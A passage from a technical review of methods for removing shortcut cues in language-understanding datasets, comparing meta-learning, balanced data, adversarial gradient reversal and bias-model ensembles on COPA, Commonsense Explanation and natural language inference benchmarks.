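RoBERTa's gain may come from more data rather than from balance. With 500 balanced questions, its hard score was 85.4%, almost the same as with 500 original ones, and ALBERT's hard score fell by four points. But the half-size set presumably consists of 250 mirrored pairs, which would give it only half as many different answer choices as the original, and this loss of variety may have hidden a benefit from balancing. A clean comparison would need 1,000 unbalanced questions, but COPA has only 500 outside its test set.

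After training on all 1,000 balanced questions, each model's scores on the easy and hard subsets were within about a point of each other. The easy questions therefore do not seem much easier in themselves, and the gap between the two scores after ordinary training is a reasonable, if rough, measure of how much a model relies on cues.

The 2019 study also kept the pretrained weights fixed and trained only a simple classifier on the models' internal representations. With balanced data, BERT's easy score again fell, from 80.5% to 72.6%, and its hard score rose from 66.3% to 69.1%. RoBERTa's easy score fell from 79.6% to 73.3%, and its hard score rose from 74.4% to 78.8%. So a model can pick up COPA's cues even when its pretrained weights are not fine-tuned.

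Another test measured how strongly each word affects the model's score for a choice. After training on balanced data, BERT became less sensitive to several words that predict the answer in the original data, such as "mother" and "went". RoBERTa showed no clear trend, although balanced data had improved its score on the hard questions.

### The 2021 results on COPA

Kavumba and colleagues compared the meta-learned model with two models trained the ordinary way, one on the 500 original questions and the other on all 1,000 balanced questions. The meta-learned model was trained with 450 original questions in the inner loop and 100 debiased questions in the outer loop.

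Balanced COPA required 500 new premises. Meta-learning would need at most 100, a reduction of at least 80%. The exact number is uncertain because the published description does not say how the group chose the 100 debiased questions. If every question was new, there would be 100 new premises. Fifty complete mirrored pairs would contain 50, and a random draw of 100 questions from Balanced COPA would contain about the same number.

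The table gives accuracy in percent, with the gap between the easy and hard scores in the last column.

| Model | Training | Easy | Hard | Overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 500 original | 90.5 | 83.9 | 86.4 | 6.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1,000 balanced | 90.0 | 88.1 | 88.8 | 1.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | Meta-learned | 92.6 | 89.7 | 90.8 | 2.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 500 original | 80.0 | 71.3 | 74.6 | 8.7 |
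| RoBERTa-base | 1,000 balanced | 78.4 | 78.1 | 78.2 | 0.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | Meta-learned | 87.9 | 78.4 | 82.0 | 9.5 |

Compared with training on the original questions, meta-learning gave RoBERTa-large 4 more correct answers on the easy questions and 18 more on the hard ones. For RoBERTa-base, the gains were 15 and 22. Meta-learning's total lead over training on the balanced dataset was smaller, at 5 easy and 5 hard questions for RoBERTa-large, and 18 easy questions and 1 hard question for RoBERTa-base.

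A score near 90% on 310 questions has a standard error of about 1.7 points, or 5 questions, which is as large as RoBERTa-large's lead on the hard subset. Both models answered the same questions, so a more exact comparison would count only those that one model got right and the other got wrong. If there are $n$ of these and neither model is really better, the lead has a standard error of $\sqrt{n}$. A lead of 5 would reach two standard errors only if the models disagreed on 6 questions or fewer. They made 32 and 37 errors, so they probably disagreed on more than 6.

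RoBERTa-base's lead on the easy questions is harder to attribute to the choice of test questions. It made 23 errors there and the other model made 41, so exactly one of them was wrong on at most 64 questions. Even if the number was 64, its lead of 18 would be 2.25 standard errors.

Scores also vary randomly between training runs. In the 2019 study, RoBERTa-large's score on the hard questions varied by 0.8 points with balanced data and 2.0 points with original data, or about 2 and 6 questions. If the meta-learned model varies as much as the model trained on original data, a difference of 5 questions between two single runs would not be unusual. No comparable figures exist for RoBERTa-base.

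Kavumba and colleagues do not report the number of runs or the spread for these results. The COPA scores probably come from single runs, because every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of questions and the easy and hard counts add up exactly to the overall score, which would seldom happen with averages over three runs.

Two other studies help check the balanced baseline. The 2019 average for RoBERTa-large on the hard questions was 89.0%, which would reduce meta-learning's lead to about 2 questions. Han and Wang (2021), in *Doing Good or Doing Right?*, trained the same model with 20 seeds, discarded runs that failed to fit the training data, and averaged 87.0%, which would increase the lead to about 8. Their overall average was 87.3%, compared with 89.0% in 2019 and 88.8% in 2021. The meta-learned model's 90.8% is above all three, so a small overall advantage is plausible.

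Meta-learning also compares well with a balanced set of similar size. RoBERTa-large scored 86.1% with the half-size set in the 2019 study, which had 500 questions and probably 250 new premises. The meta-learned model scored nearly five points higher with 550 questions and fewer new premises, although the two results come from different experiments.

The gap column only partly supports the claim that meta-learning removes the shortcut. Kavumba and colleagues treat a gap between easy and hard scores as a sign that a model exploits cues. Meta-learning cut this gap by more than half for RoBERTa-large. For RoBERTa-base, the gap grew slightly, from 8.7 to 9.5 points, while balanced data nearly eliminated it. The meta-learned RoBERTa-base is clearly more accurate than the one trained on original questions, but by this measure it relies on cues just as much.

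Relying less on shortcuts also doesn't explain the improvement on easy questions, because cues help on those questions. Kavumba and colleagues present the improvement as an advantage over earlier methods, which usually lose accuracy there. The model may have learned the task better, but a poor baseline run would produce the same improvement.

Unequal tuning probably did not favor the meta-learned model. The settings listed for the COPA baselines allow 480 combinations of learning rate, batch size and other options, and the group picked the combination that did best on the validation data. They did not tune the meta-learning step sizes this way. The search may have helped the baselines only a little, because the validation set was a tenth of the original training set, or 50 questions.

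Kavumba and colleagues also compared their model with entries on the public leaderboard of SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests that includes COPA. Their single RoBERTa-large scored 90.8%, one question better than the 90.6% of a RoBERTa-large ensemble (several trained models combined). It tied with an ensemble that also included ALBERT-xxlarge. But a single ALBERT-xxlarge with ordinary fine-tuning had already scored 92.1% in the 2020 follow-up, so switching to a stronger model raised accuracy more than meta-learning did.

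### Results on Commonsense Explanation

For the second dataset, Kavumba and colleagues built the debiased set from existing questions. They took 288 hard questions at random and added 288 easy ones so that the model would not lose accuracy on those.

| Model | Training | Easy | Hard | Overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | Ordinary | 98.0 | 79.1 | 93.8 | 18.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | Meta-learned | 98.9 | 87.1 | 96.2 | 11.8 |
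| RoBERTa-base | Ordinary | 95.0 | 62.1 | 87.7 | 32.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | Meta-learned | 97.6 | 78.6 | 93.4 | 19.0 |

These gains are much larger. On hard questions, RoBERTa-base improves by 16.5 points, or about 74 of 449 questions, and RoBERTa-large by 8 points, or about 36. Even if the ordinary and meta-learned models never made the same error, these gains would be about 4.5 and 2.9 standard errors. Chance in the selection of test questions is therefore unlikely to explain them, though the variation between training runs is again unknown.

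The easy half of the 576 questions still contains the cues, so the set is not strictly debiased. On the test set, the answer-only version of RoBERTa-base got 82.1% of the questions right, including all 1,572 easy ones but only about 19% of the hard ones. At those rates, it would score about 60% on an equal mix of easy and hard questions, well above the 33.3% expected by chance. Bringing it down to chance would require roughly five hard questions for every easy one. The outer loop therefore uses data in which the cues predict the answer less well than usual, but still better than chance.

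The selection method may also make the gain look more general than it is. In both the outer loop and the test, a question counts as hard if an answer-only model gets it wrong. A model trained on data that is half hard questions could learn what is typical of questions selected this way, including cues that led the answer-only model to the wrong answer.

Kavumba and colleagues do not say which part of the data the 288 hard questions came from. They describe an easy/hard split only for the 2,021 test questions. If they drew the debiased set from these test questions and did not remove it from the test, the meta-learned model trained on 64% of the hard questions used to evaluate it.

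The reported scores offer some evidence against an overlap. They match a test on all 2,021 questions. With the 576 removed and the same accuracy on each subset, RoBERTa-base would have scored about 95.5% overall instead of 93.4%. If the test contained the debiased questions and the model had memorized their answers, a hard score of 78.6% would mean that it got only 65 of the other 161 hard questions right. That is 40%, far below the 62.1% from ordinary training. An overlap is still possible, because the model may not have memorized the answers.

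The questions could have come from the larger release for the 2020 shared task, which Wang and colleagues divided into 10,000 training, 997 development and 1,000 test questions. *CS-NLP team at SemEval-2020 Task 4* (2020) describes the original 2,021 questions as a separate trial set. If the 288 hard questions came from the development set, at least 29% of that set would have to be hard, compared with 22% of the 2,021. This is possible because the cues are weaker in the development questions.

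This dataset has no balanced-data baseline, so the results do not show whether meta-learning beats balancing on it. The nearest substitute is an automatic method from the same group, described in *None the wiser?* (Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues, 2021). The method adds "None of the above" to every question, then copies each question with a different statement. For example, one question asks why "she danced to the piano" makes no sense, and the correct reason is that a piano cannot be danced to. The copy replaces the statement with "he types using a piano", which makes "None of the above" correct.

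With this training data, RoBERTa's accuracy on 125 hard questions rose from 51.2% to 62.1%, or about 14 more correct answers. But its accuracy on the other 1,896 questions fell from 96.8% to 95.7%, or about 21 fewer, so its overall accuracy fell slightly from 93.9% to 93.7%. Meta-learning raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy from 93.8% to 96.2% on a test set of the same size.

The comparison favors meta-learning, but adding "None of the above" balances the data less thoroughly than mirrored pairs do. A model can still use "not" to pick the most likely of the three reasons, and it needs the statement only to decide between that reason and "None of the above".

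*None the wiser?* also tests shortcuts more directly, by training models on full questions and then removing the statement at test time. Without the statement, accuracy fell to 76.0% for the RoBERTa model trained in the ordinary way and to 61.3% for the one trained with the added choice, so the second model depended more on the statement. Kavumba and colleagues did not report this test for their meta-learned models, although it would have helped show whether the higher scores on hard questions came from relying less on shortcuts.

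### Similarity between premise and choice

Mirroring leaves in place the cues that link the premise to a choice, and Han and Wang argue that it makes models rely more on one of these cues, topic similarity. Each pair of choices appears twice, so the main clue left is the match between premise and choice. A model that scored only the similarity between the premise and each choice reached 66.8% on COPA, close to the 69.5% Han and Wang got by fine-tuning BERT.

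In their first test, Han and Wang added a third choice to the questions given to trained models. The choice was either a random sentence from the test set or the premise, which cannot be its own cause or effect but is perfectly similar to itself. RoBERTa-large trained on the original questions scored 83.3% with the random sentence and 66.7% with the premise. After balanced training, the scores were 85.6% and 65.7%, a larger drop.

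Repeating the premise as an answer choice is an unnatural test, since models aren't trained to reject such a choice. The second test is fairer. It pairs one plausible cause with one plausible effect for each of COPA's 500 test premises, and the model is asked for each in turn. For "The accident was my fault", the cause is "I was absent-minded" and the effect is "I felt guilty". Both choices fit the topic, and a model that ignores whether the question asks for a cause or an effect gets exactly half of the questions right.

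Han and Wang also proposed a remedy. It swaps the roles of cause and effect for each training question and penalizes the model for preferring either choice, on the assumption that neither is then correct. If $z_0^r$ and $z_1^r$ are the model's scores for the two choices after the swap, the training loss is

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,(z_0^r - z_1^r)^2$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss and $\lambda = 0.01$. The table gives the drop caused by the premise as a third choice, in points, and the accuracy on the cause-or-effect test, in percent. DeBERTa is a later model from Microsoft.

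| Model | Drop, original data | Drop, balanced data | Cause or effect, original data | Cause or effect, balanced data | Cause or effect, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 47.6 | 50.3 | 51.5 | 51.1 | 64.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 16.6 | 19.9 | 73.0 | 69.2 | 83.9 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 14.7 | 25.2 | 80.5 | 71.4 | 86.7 |
| DeBERTa-large | 12.9 | 12.2 | 72.3 | 69.8 | 86.3 |

All four models did worse on the cause-or-effect test after balanced training, and three of the four had a larger drop with the premise as a distractor. The evidence is strongest for ALBERT. For BERT, the difference on the cause-or-effect test is only 0.4 points, and its scores near 50% suggest that it ignored the direction of the question either way. Han and Wang give averages over up to 20 runs but no spread, so the smaller differences are hard to judge.

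Of the two methods, each worked best against the weakness it was designed to fix. Balanced data was meant to improve performance on COPA's hard questions, where RoBERTa-large scored 83.1% with ordinary training, 84.5% with the penalty and 87.0% with balanced data.

This criticism applies to the 2021 procedure too, because its debiased questions for COPA came from Balanced COPA. A model that relies on similarity should do well on most of those questions, so the outer loop should do little to correct that reliance. Adding cause-or-effect pairs to the debiased set might help, but neither group tested a meta-learned model on such questions.

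### Balancing by word overlap

Evidence from natural language inference also shows that a small balanced set may not be enough. Word overlap is a common cue in this task. Models tend to conclude that the second sentence follows from the first when the first contains all of its words. The HANS test set consists entirely of such pairs, and in half of them the second sentence does not follow. *Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) used HANS to see how quickly BERT learns the cue.

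Before fine-tuning, BERT correctly answered 57.5% of the HANS pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first and 53.1% of those in which it does not, so it had no strong preference for either answer. After fine-tuning on 32 ordinary examples per label, about 100 in total, it scored 98.3% and 3.3%, because it answered "follows" almost every time.

Rajaee and colleagues then balanced the training examples across four levels of overlap within each label. With 32 examples per label, accuracy on pairs whose second sentence does not follow from the first rose to 21.5%, but varied by 13.4 points between runs. It was 35.1% with 64 examples per label and 7.7% with 128. Larger balanced sets did not solve the problem. With 512 examples per label, this accuracy was 15.8%, and accuracy on ordinary MNLI questions was 53.2%, compared with 61.4% for unbalanced data.

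These experiments used ordinary training on the balanced examples, without an outer loop, so they do not test meta-learning. But they show that removing the correlation between a cue and the label from a small sample does not guarantee that a model will ignore the cue. Only about a quarter of the balanced examples had complete overlap, which is the case HANS tests, so at 32 examples per label the model saw about eight such examples of each label.

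The examples that break a cue may also matter less than their role suggests. Rajaee and colleagues studied a method that trains a model on all of MNLI, then fine-tunes it on about 66,000 examples that a simple model had failed to learn or had forgotten. This raised RoBERTa-base's accuracy on HANS from 73.3% to 78.9%. When the 782 examples in which all the words overlapped but the second sentence did not follow from the first were removed, accuracy was 79.1%. Accuracy on the HANS pairs whose second sentence does not follow fell from 69.7% to 66.1%, but this was still far above the 48.2% from ordinary training, so most of the benefit came from other difficult examples.

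Correcting how a model responds to high word overlap can also leave the opposite error in place. Rajaee and colleagues found that models tend to answer "does not follow" when the two sentences share few words. The debiasing methods they tested improved results for complete overlap but did not correct this error. A debiased set made only of high-overlap examples would have the same limitation.

### No repetition on current models

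No published study appears to have repeated the 2019 or 2021 comparison on a current language model. COPA is now too easy for this comparison. *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (2024) reports near-perfect scores for some large language models, and a model with 98% accuracy makes only 10 errors on the 500 test questions, too few to compare training methods usefully.

Models may also have been trained on COPA's source articles, which date mainly from August and September 2008, as *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. A more direct problem is that the questions themselves have been public for over a decade, so a model could have memorized the answers. A useful repeat of the experiment would need new questions on which current models still do clearly worse when the cues mislead them.

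## Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training is meant to remove a shortcut without any debiased examples. It adds a second classifier that detects the cue, and trains the rest of the model to make that classifier fail. Kavumba and colleagues used it as a baseline for meta-learning, and it scored well below ordinary training.

In this field, "adversarial" can also describe methods that don't hide anything from a classifier. One is to change a model's inputs so that it makes mistakes, then train on the changed inputs. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) applies this to shortcuts by replacing each cue word with another known cue word that the loss is more sensitive to. Another is to build a dataset that defeats a particular model, for example by discarding the questions the model gets right, as Ovcharov did with Claude Haiku.

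### Gradient reversal

The model has an *encoder*, which turns text into vectors of numbers called representations, and a task head, which uses the representations of the premise and the choices to pick an answer. Adversarial training adds a second head, the *adversary*, which has to pick the correct answer from the choices alone. It can succeed only through features of the choices that predict the label. Each training step runs as follows:

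1. The encoder computes the representations.
2. The task head predicts the answer, with loss $L_{\text{task}}$.
3. The adversary predicts the answer from the choices, with loss $L_{\text{adv}}$.
4. Both heads take ordinary gradient steps, so the adversary gets better at using cues.
5. On its way from the adversary back to the encoder, the gradient passes through a *gradient reversal layer*, which flips its sign. The encoder therefore changes in the direction that makes the adversary worse, while still following the task gradient.

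The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_{\text{Loss}}\, L_{\text{adv}}$$

The setting $\lambda_{\text{Loss}}$ is the weight of the adversary's loss, and a second setting, $\lambda_{\text{Enc}}$, scales the gradient after the reversal. If $\omega$ stands for the encoder's parameters, their update is

$$\omega \leftarrow \omega - \alpha\left(\nabla_\omega L_{\text{task}} - \lambda_{\text{Loss}}\lambda_{\text{Enc}}\nabla_\omega L_{\text{adv}}\right)$$

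The pressure on the encoder to hide cues thus depends on the product of the two settings.

The method comes from work on natural language inference, where the first sentence is the premise $P$, the second is the hypothesis $H$, and the adversary sees only the hypothesis. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, give a probabilistic reason for subtracting the adversary's loss. A model that had to predict the premise from the hypothesis and the label $y$ could not succeed by using cues in the hypothesis alone. By Bayes' rule,

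$$\log p(P \mid H, y) = \log p(y \mid P, H) - \log p(y \mid H) + \log p(P \mid H)$$

The first term is the ordinary task objective, and the adversary estimates the second. Subtracting the second term rewards the model only for what the premise adds. The last term is constant if premises and hypotheses are paired at random.

They tested this on artificial data in which each sentence is a single letter, and the hypothesis follows from the premise if the letters match. In the training data, every hypothesis that follows also has an extra "c". A model trained normally learned to look for the "c" and scored 50% on test data without it. Gradient reversal reached 100% with strong enough settings, but never rose above 50% when the scaling factor for the reversed gradient was 1 or less. This is a favorable case, because the encoder can drop the "c" without losing the letter the task requires.

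### The adversarial baseline in the 2021 study

The table compares ordinary training with adversarial training on the original data. All figures are percentages, except the gaps, which are in points.

| Dataset and model | Easy, ordinary | Easy, adversarial | Hard, ordinary | Hard, adversarial | Gap, ordinary | Gap, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA, RoBERTa-large | 90.5 | 70.0 | 83.9 | 56.5 | 6.6 | 13.5 |
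| COPA, RoBERTa-base | 80.0 | 76.3 | 71.3 | 57.0 | 8.7 | 19.3 |
| Commonsense Explanation, RoBERTa-large | 98.0 | 94.0 | 79.1 | 59.0 | 18.9 | 35.0 |
| Commonsense Explanation, RoBERTa-base | 95.0 | 93.8 | 62.1 | 54.8 | 32.9 | 39.0 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy most on the hard questions, and the accuracy gap between easy and hard questions widened in all four cases. A model that stopped using cues should instead lose accuracy mainly on the easy questions, where cues help. On COPA, the adversarially trained RoBERTa-large answered 56.5% of the 310 hard questions correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The meta-learned version scored 89.7% on the same questions.

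One possible cause is that the answer choices contain task information as well as cues. The adversary learns from the correct answers, not from a list of cues, so the encoder has to hide everything in a choice that helps predict the answer. In the correct reason "Apple can not be drunk", the "not" is a cue, but the model also needs the information that the sentence is about drinking apples. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) makes this objection to adversarial training in general, arguing that the features a hypothesis-only model uses can include information the full model needs.

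Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that such damage can occur even under favorable conditions. Their adversary predicts a separate label for the unwanted concept, such as whether a sentence contains a negation. They assume that the representation separates concept features from task features, and that the concept features alone predict the concept perfectly. A classifier for the concept may still use task features, because doing so can widen its margin, the distance between its decision boundary and the nearest examples. Adversarial training can then leave the concept in place, remove task features, or both. The conflict is more direct in the 2021 baseline, because the adversary and the task head predict the same label.

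RoBERTa's design may have made matters worse. The original method used a model that encodes the two sentences separately, so the adversary could receive a representation of one sentence alone. RoBERTa normally processes the premise and a choice together, so each word's representation can draw on all the other words. Kavumba and colleagues do not explain how they obtained a representation of the choice. If it came from joint processing, it also contained information about the premise, and the encoder was being trained to remove information the task head needed. If they encoded the choice separately, the encoder could have learned to remove information about the answer only when no premise was present, which would leave the shortcut intact in normal use.

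### Whether the baseline is fair

Kavumba and colleagues tuned the method's two strength settings, trying ten values between 0.1 and 1 for each, and reported the combination that did best on the development data.

This search makes the poor result harder to explain. At the weakest combination, the product of the two settings is 0.01, so the encoder receives only a hundredth of the adversary's gradient. Training should then be almost the same as ordinary training, which reached 86.4% overall on COPA with RoBERTa-large. Yet the selected adversarial model scored 61.6%. The development set probably had only 50 questions, but a model that scores 62% would still seldom beat one that scores 86%. An overly strong adversary therefore can't fully explain the result unless every weaker setting also failed.

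Unstable training, which Han and Wang also saw with RoBERTa-large on COPA, may have contributed. But instability would have to affect nearly all of the 100 combinations to explain this result, and it would not easily explain the 20-point drop on Commonsense Explanation, which has 10,000 training questions in its shared-task release. A systematic problem, such as an unsuitable learning rate or the way the adversary received its input, seems more likely. Kavumba and colleagues list no learning rate or number of runs for this baseline. Although the result is good evidence that their version of adversarial training failed, it only weakly supports the claim that meta-learning is better than a well-implemented version.

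### Earlier results on natural language inference

Kavumba and colleagues describe the drop as expected and similar to earlier findings on inference, but the earlier drop was much smaller. In *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) trained the InferSent model on SNLI, a large inference dataset. A hypothesis-only model scores about 69% on SNLI, compared with 34% for always giving the most common label. Gradient reversal lowered InferSent's test accuracy from 84.22% to 83.56%. On SNLI-hard, the test examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, accuracy fell from 68.02% to 66.27%. A second version, which paired some hypotheses with a random premise and reversed the gradient on those pairs, scored much lower, with 78.30% on the full test set and 55.60% on SNLI-hard.

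The encoder had also learned to defeat one particular classifier without removing the cues. When Belinkov and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new hypothesis-only classifier on its output, the classifier did nearly as well as one trained without any adversary. Even on the output of an untrained, random encoder, a classifier reached 63.26% accuracy, probably because the fixed word vectors already contained the cues.

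In their companion paper, Belinkov and colleagues tested SNLI-trained models on 12 other test sets, choosing the settings separately for each. Gradient reversal raised accuracy on 9 of them, mostly by less than two points.

Using more adversaries makes the cues harder to recover. In *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020) trained InferSent against up to 20 adversaries at once. Afterwards, new classifiers recovered the label from the frozen hypothesis representation with up to 53% accuracy, compared with 62% with one adversary and 66% with none. Accuracy on SNLI-hard rose by 1.7 points with 20 adversaries and 1.2 points with one, and only the larger gain was statistically significant. A single adversary with a very high weight sharply reduced the model's overall accuracy, but 20 adversaries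 did not. But all these adversaries were linear. After InferSent was trained against ten of them, a nonlinear classifier still reached 66%, so the cues remained in a form that the linear adversaries could not detect.

The gradient reversal layer may be part of the difficulty. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which studies how to defend language models against jailbreaks, reports that gradient reversal worked less well than alternating between training the classifier and training the main model.

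### HypoNLI

In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) compared adversarial training with *down-sampling*, which removes training examples that contain cues. They searched SNLI for short word patterns that predict a label. For example, 85.2% of the hypotheses containing "video games" contradict their premise. They called a test example easy if every such pattern in it pointed to the correct label, and hard if every pattern pointed to a wrong one. This definition of "hard" is stricter than the one used for COPA, which includes questions without cues.

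The table gives InferSent's accuracy on SNLI in percent. The weighted versions give training examples without the patterns more weight for the task head, and examples with the patterns more weight for the adversary.

| Training | Overall | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 97.2 | 58.9 |
| Down-sampling, 67% of the data kept | 82.9 | 90.4 | 60.0 |
| Random 67% of the data | 83.5 | 96.9 | 56.6 |
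| Weighting without an adversary | 84.1 | 95.5 | 61.7 |
| Adversary | 81.6 | 92.5 | 59.9 |
| Adversary and weighting | 82.2 | 86.9 | 63.3 |
| Adversary and weights adjusted during training | 80.9 | 78.2 | 67.3 |

The plain adversary raised accuracy on hard examples by one point but lowered overall accuracy by almost three. Weighting without an adversary did better on all three measures. Liu and colleagues suggest that the adversary interferes with the encoding of sentences that contain no cue, and that weighting reduces this interference by directing the adversary to sentences that contain one. The combined methods did best on the hard examples, but the same kind of patterns determined both the training weights and which test examples counted as hard, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other cues.

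Down-sampling did about as well as the plain adversary on hard examples and lost less accuracy overall. But strict filtering leaves too little data. When Liu and colleagues removed every example with a pattern that predicted its label more than half the time, only 4% of the training set remained. The accuracy gap between easy and hard examples shrank to 8.6 points, but accuracy on the hard ones was 56.0%, lower than when training on the full dataset.

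### Bias-model ensembles

Instead of trying to erase cues from the representation, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues change how much the model learns from each example. They train a *bias-only model*, which sees only the part of the input that contains the cue, and combine its predictions with those of the main model during training. This is called a *product of experts*. If $p_B$ and $p_M$ are the probabilities from the bias-only and main models, the combined probability of the label $y$ is

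$$p_C(y) = \frac{p_B(y)\,p_M(y)}{\sum_k p_B(k)\,p_M(k)}$$

Suppose a question has two choices and the main model assigns 50% to each. If the bias-only model assigns 90% to the correct choice, the combined probability is also 90%. The gradient on the main model's score for that choice is proportional to the remaining error, which is 0.1 instead of the 0.5 it would be without the bias-only model. If the cue points to the wrong choice, so that the bias-only model assigns 10% to the correct one, the error is 0.9 and the gradient is nine times as large. At test time, only the main model is used.

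Their other method, *debiased focal loss*, multiplies the loss on each example by $(1 - p_B(y))^2$. The two questions in the same example would get weights of 0.01 and 0.81. This is a form of example weighting that takes its weights from a bias-only model instead of a debiased set.

The table gives SNLI accuracy in percent. The gradient reversal figures come from Belinkov and colleagues, whose ordinary baseline scored slightly lower on the hard examples.

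| Training | InferSent, test | InferSent, hard | BERT, test | BERT, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.24 | 68.91 | 90.53 | 80.53 |
| Gradient reversal | 83.56 | 66.27 | – | – |
| Product of experts | 80.35 | 73.69 | 90.11 | 82.15 |
| Debiased focal loss | 73.54 | 73.05 | 89.57 | 83.01 |

The product of experts and the focal loss both beat gradient reversal on the hard examples. Both lowered InferSent's overall accuracy, especially the focal loss, but they lowered BERT's by at most one point. Across 13 test sets, however, Stacey and colleagues found that the product of experts improved InferSent by an average of 1.2 points, while 20 adversaries improved it by 2.5. A bias-model ensemble would have been a stronger baseline for the 2021 study than gradient reversal, and the answer-only models it needs already existed.

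### What each method needs to know in advance

Adversarial training and bias-model ensembles require someone to know where the cue is, because the adversary or bias-only model must receive that part of the input and nothing that would let it do the real task. They do not protect against cues elsewhere. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI against cues in the hypothesis, its accuracy on HANS, the word-overlap test, was 60.4% with the product of experts, compared with 61.9% for ordinary training. A bias-only model designed for overlap raised accuracy to 66.3%. Input perturbation, as in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, requires even more detail, the position of each cue word.

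Meta-learning needs a debiased set, but its training procedure doesn't require anyone to specify the cue. One debiased set could in principle cover several cues in different parts of the input, but the people who build it need much the same knowledge of the cues as adversarial training requires. Mirrored pairs balance the answer choices because their creators knew that these contained cues, and for Commonsense Explanation, Kavumba and colleagues used an answer-only model to find the hard questions. Unlike adversarial training, meta-learning also requires new or specially selected examples. On COPA, the adversarial baseline was trained only on the 500 original questions, not the 100 debiased ones, so the comparison partly reflects a difference in training data.

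Some later methods try to do without either kind of knowledge. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, introduced InterpoLL, which first trains a small model on the ordinary data. The examples that this model gets wrong become the *minority* examples, on the assumption that the shortcut fails on them, and the rest are the majority. During training of the main model, InterpoLL mixes the representation of each majority example $x_i$ with that of a random minority example $x_j$ that has the same label:

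$$z_i = (1 - \lambda) f(x_i) + \lambda f(x_j)$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 0.5, so the majority example contributes at least half of the mixture. Mixing weakens the cue but keeps the label correct.

BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4% to 75.6%, averaged over five runs, while its accuracy on ordinary MNLI questions fell only from 84.9% to 84.6%. In the same experiments, the product of experts reached 69.7% on HANS. RoBERTa-large improved from 74.7% to 80.1%, and the older text generator GPT2-large from 70.8% to 77.4%.

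Like MAPLE, InterpoLL still needs training examples that contradict the cue, and it can mistake mislabeled examples for these. Korakakis and colleagues report that it performs well despite label noise, but their experiment is hard to interpret. Mislabeling 5% of the examples reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained model on MNLI from 84.9% to 41.8%, an implausibly large drop for so little noise.

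Their results also cast doubt on the idea that a cue must be hard to extract from a model's representations before the model can stop relying on it. They measured how easily a classifier could extract the overlap cue from BERT's representations. The score was 2.7 after InterpoLL and 2.9 after ordinary training, a difference within the variation between runs. The cue became easier to extract after the product of experts, with a score of 3.9, even though accuracy on HANS improved.

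*CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also removes information from the representation. It addresses shortcuts based on whole concepts, such as treating any restaurant review that mentions food as positive. CURE trains a classifier to recognize the concept in a text's representation, then trains a small network to transform the representation until that classifier can do no better than guess. Another network has to reconstruct the original representation from the transformed one, which discourages the transformation from destroying other information.

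CURE raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 78.83% to 83.50% on film reviews whose concepts were balanced between positive and negative. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 74.85 to 84.51. Kocak and colleagues call the method unsupervised because people do not have to annotate the shortcuts, but GPT-4o must first label the concept in every review.

Without the reconstruction step, RoBERTa's score on Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses fell from 91.50% to 79.75%, below the 89.25% it reached with ordinary training. Kocak and colleagues think the network then made all the representations alike, which defeats the concept classifier but also removes information the task requires. The 2021 adversarial baseline had no reconstruction step, so only the task loss protected the useful information in the answer choices.

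## Whether the gain comes from the meta-learning or from the debiased examples

Kavumba and colleagues used the 100 debiased questions to train only two models, the meta-learned one and the one trained on all 1,000 Balanced COPA questions. They did not train a model on the same 450 ordinary and 100 debiased questions by a simpler method. The gain may therefore have come from the nested loops, or any sensible use of the extra questions might have given the same scores.

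Either joint training or sequential fine-tuning could serve as the missing control. Joint training mixes all 550 questions and trains on them in the usual way. Sequential fine-tuning trains on the 450 ordinary questions first and then on the 100 debiased ones. Joint training is the less exact comparison because only 18% of its examples would be debiased, whereas in Stochastic-Update Meta-Learning the gradient for every lasting update comes from debiased questions. Filling half of each joint-training batch with debiased questions would make the comparison closer, as would training on the debiased questions alone.

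### Possible causes of the gain

The meta-learned model also differs from the baselines in its optimizer and training schedule. The table lists five possible causes of the gain and what a further experiment should find if each were the main cause.

| Possible cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| New information in the debiased questions | Joint training or sequential fine-tuning on the same 550 questions does as well |
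| The trial steps | The gain disappears when the same outer updates run without trial steps |
| A different optimizer setup and number of updates | The gain remains when ordinary questions replace the debiased ones in the outer loop |
| The choice of settings and stopping point | The gain disappears when every method uses the same search and validation data |
| Chance | The gain shrinks or changes sign with new random seeds |

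The third cause is hard to judge because the published description omits $k$ and the outer batch size. With batches of 32 in both loops, the outer loop would pass over the debiased questions about 45 times if $k$ is 1, far more than the ten passes a baseline makes over its data, and about 9 times if $k$ is 5. Meta-learning on colored digits did no better than ordinary training when both loops used the same environment, which is evidence against this explanation.

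Balanced COPA contains all the original questions and all the mirrored ones, so ordinary training on it used every question that meta-learning used, apart from any held back for validation. Yet for both sizes of RoBERTa, this training produced only about half of meta-learning's gain in overall accuracy. New information in the debiased questions therefore can't explain the other half by itself.

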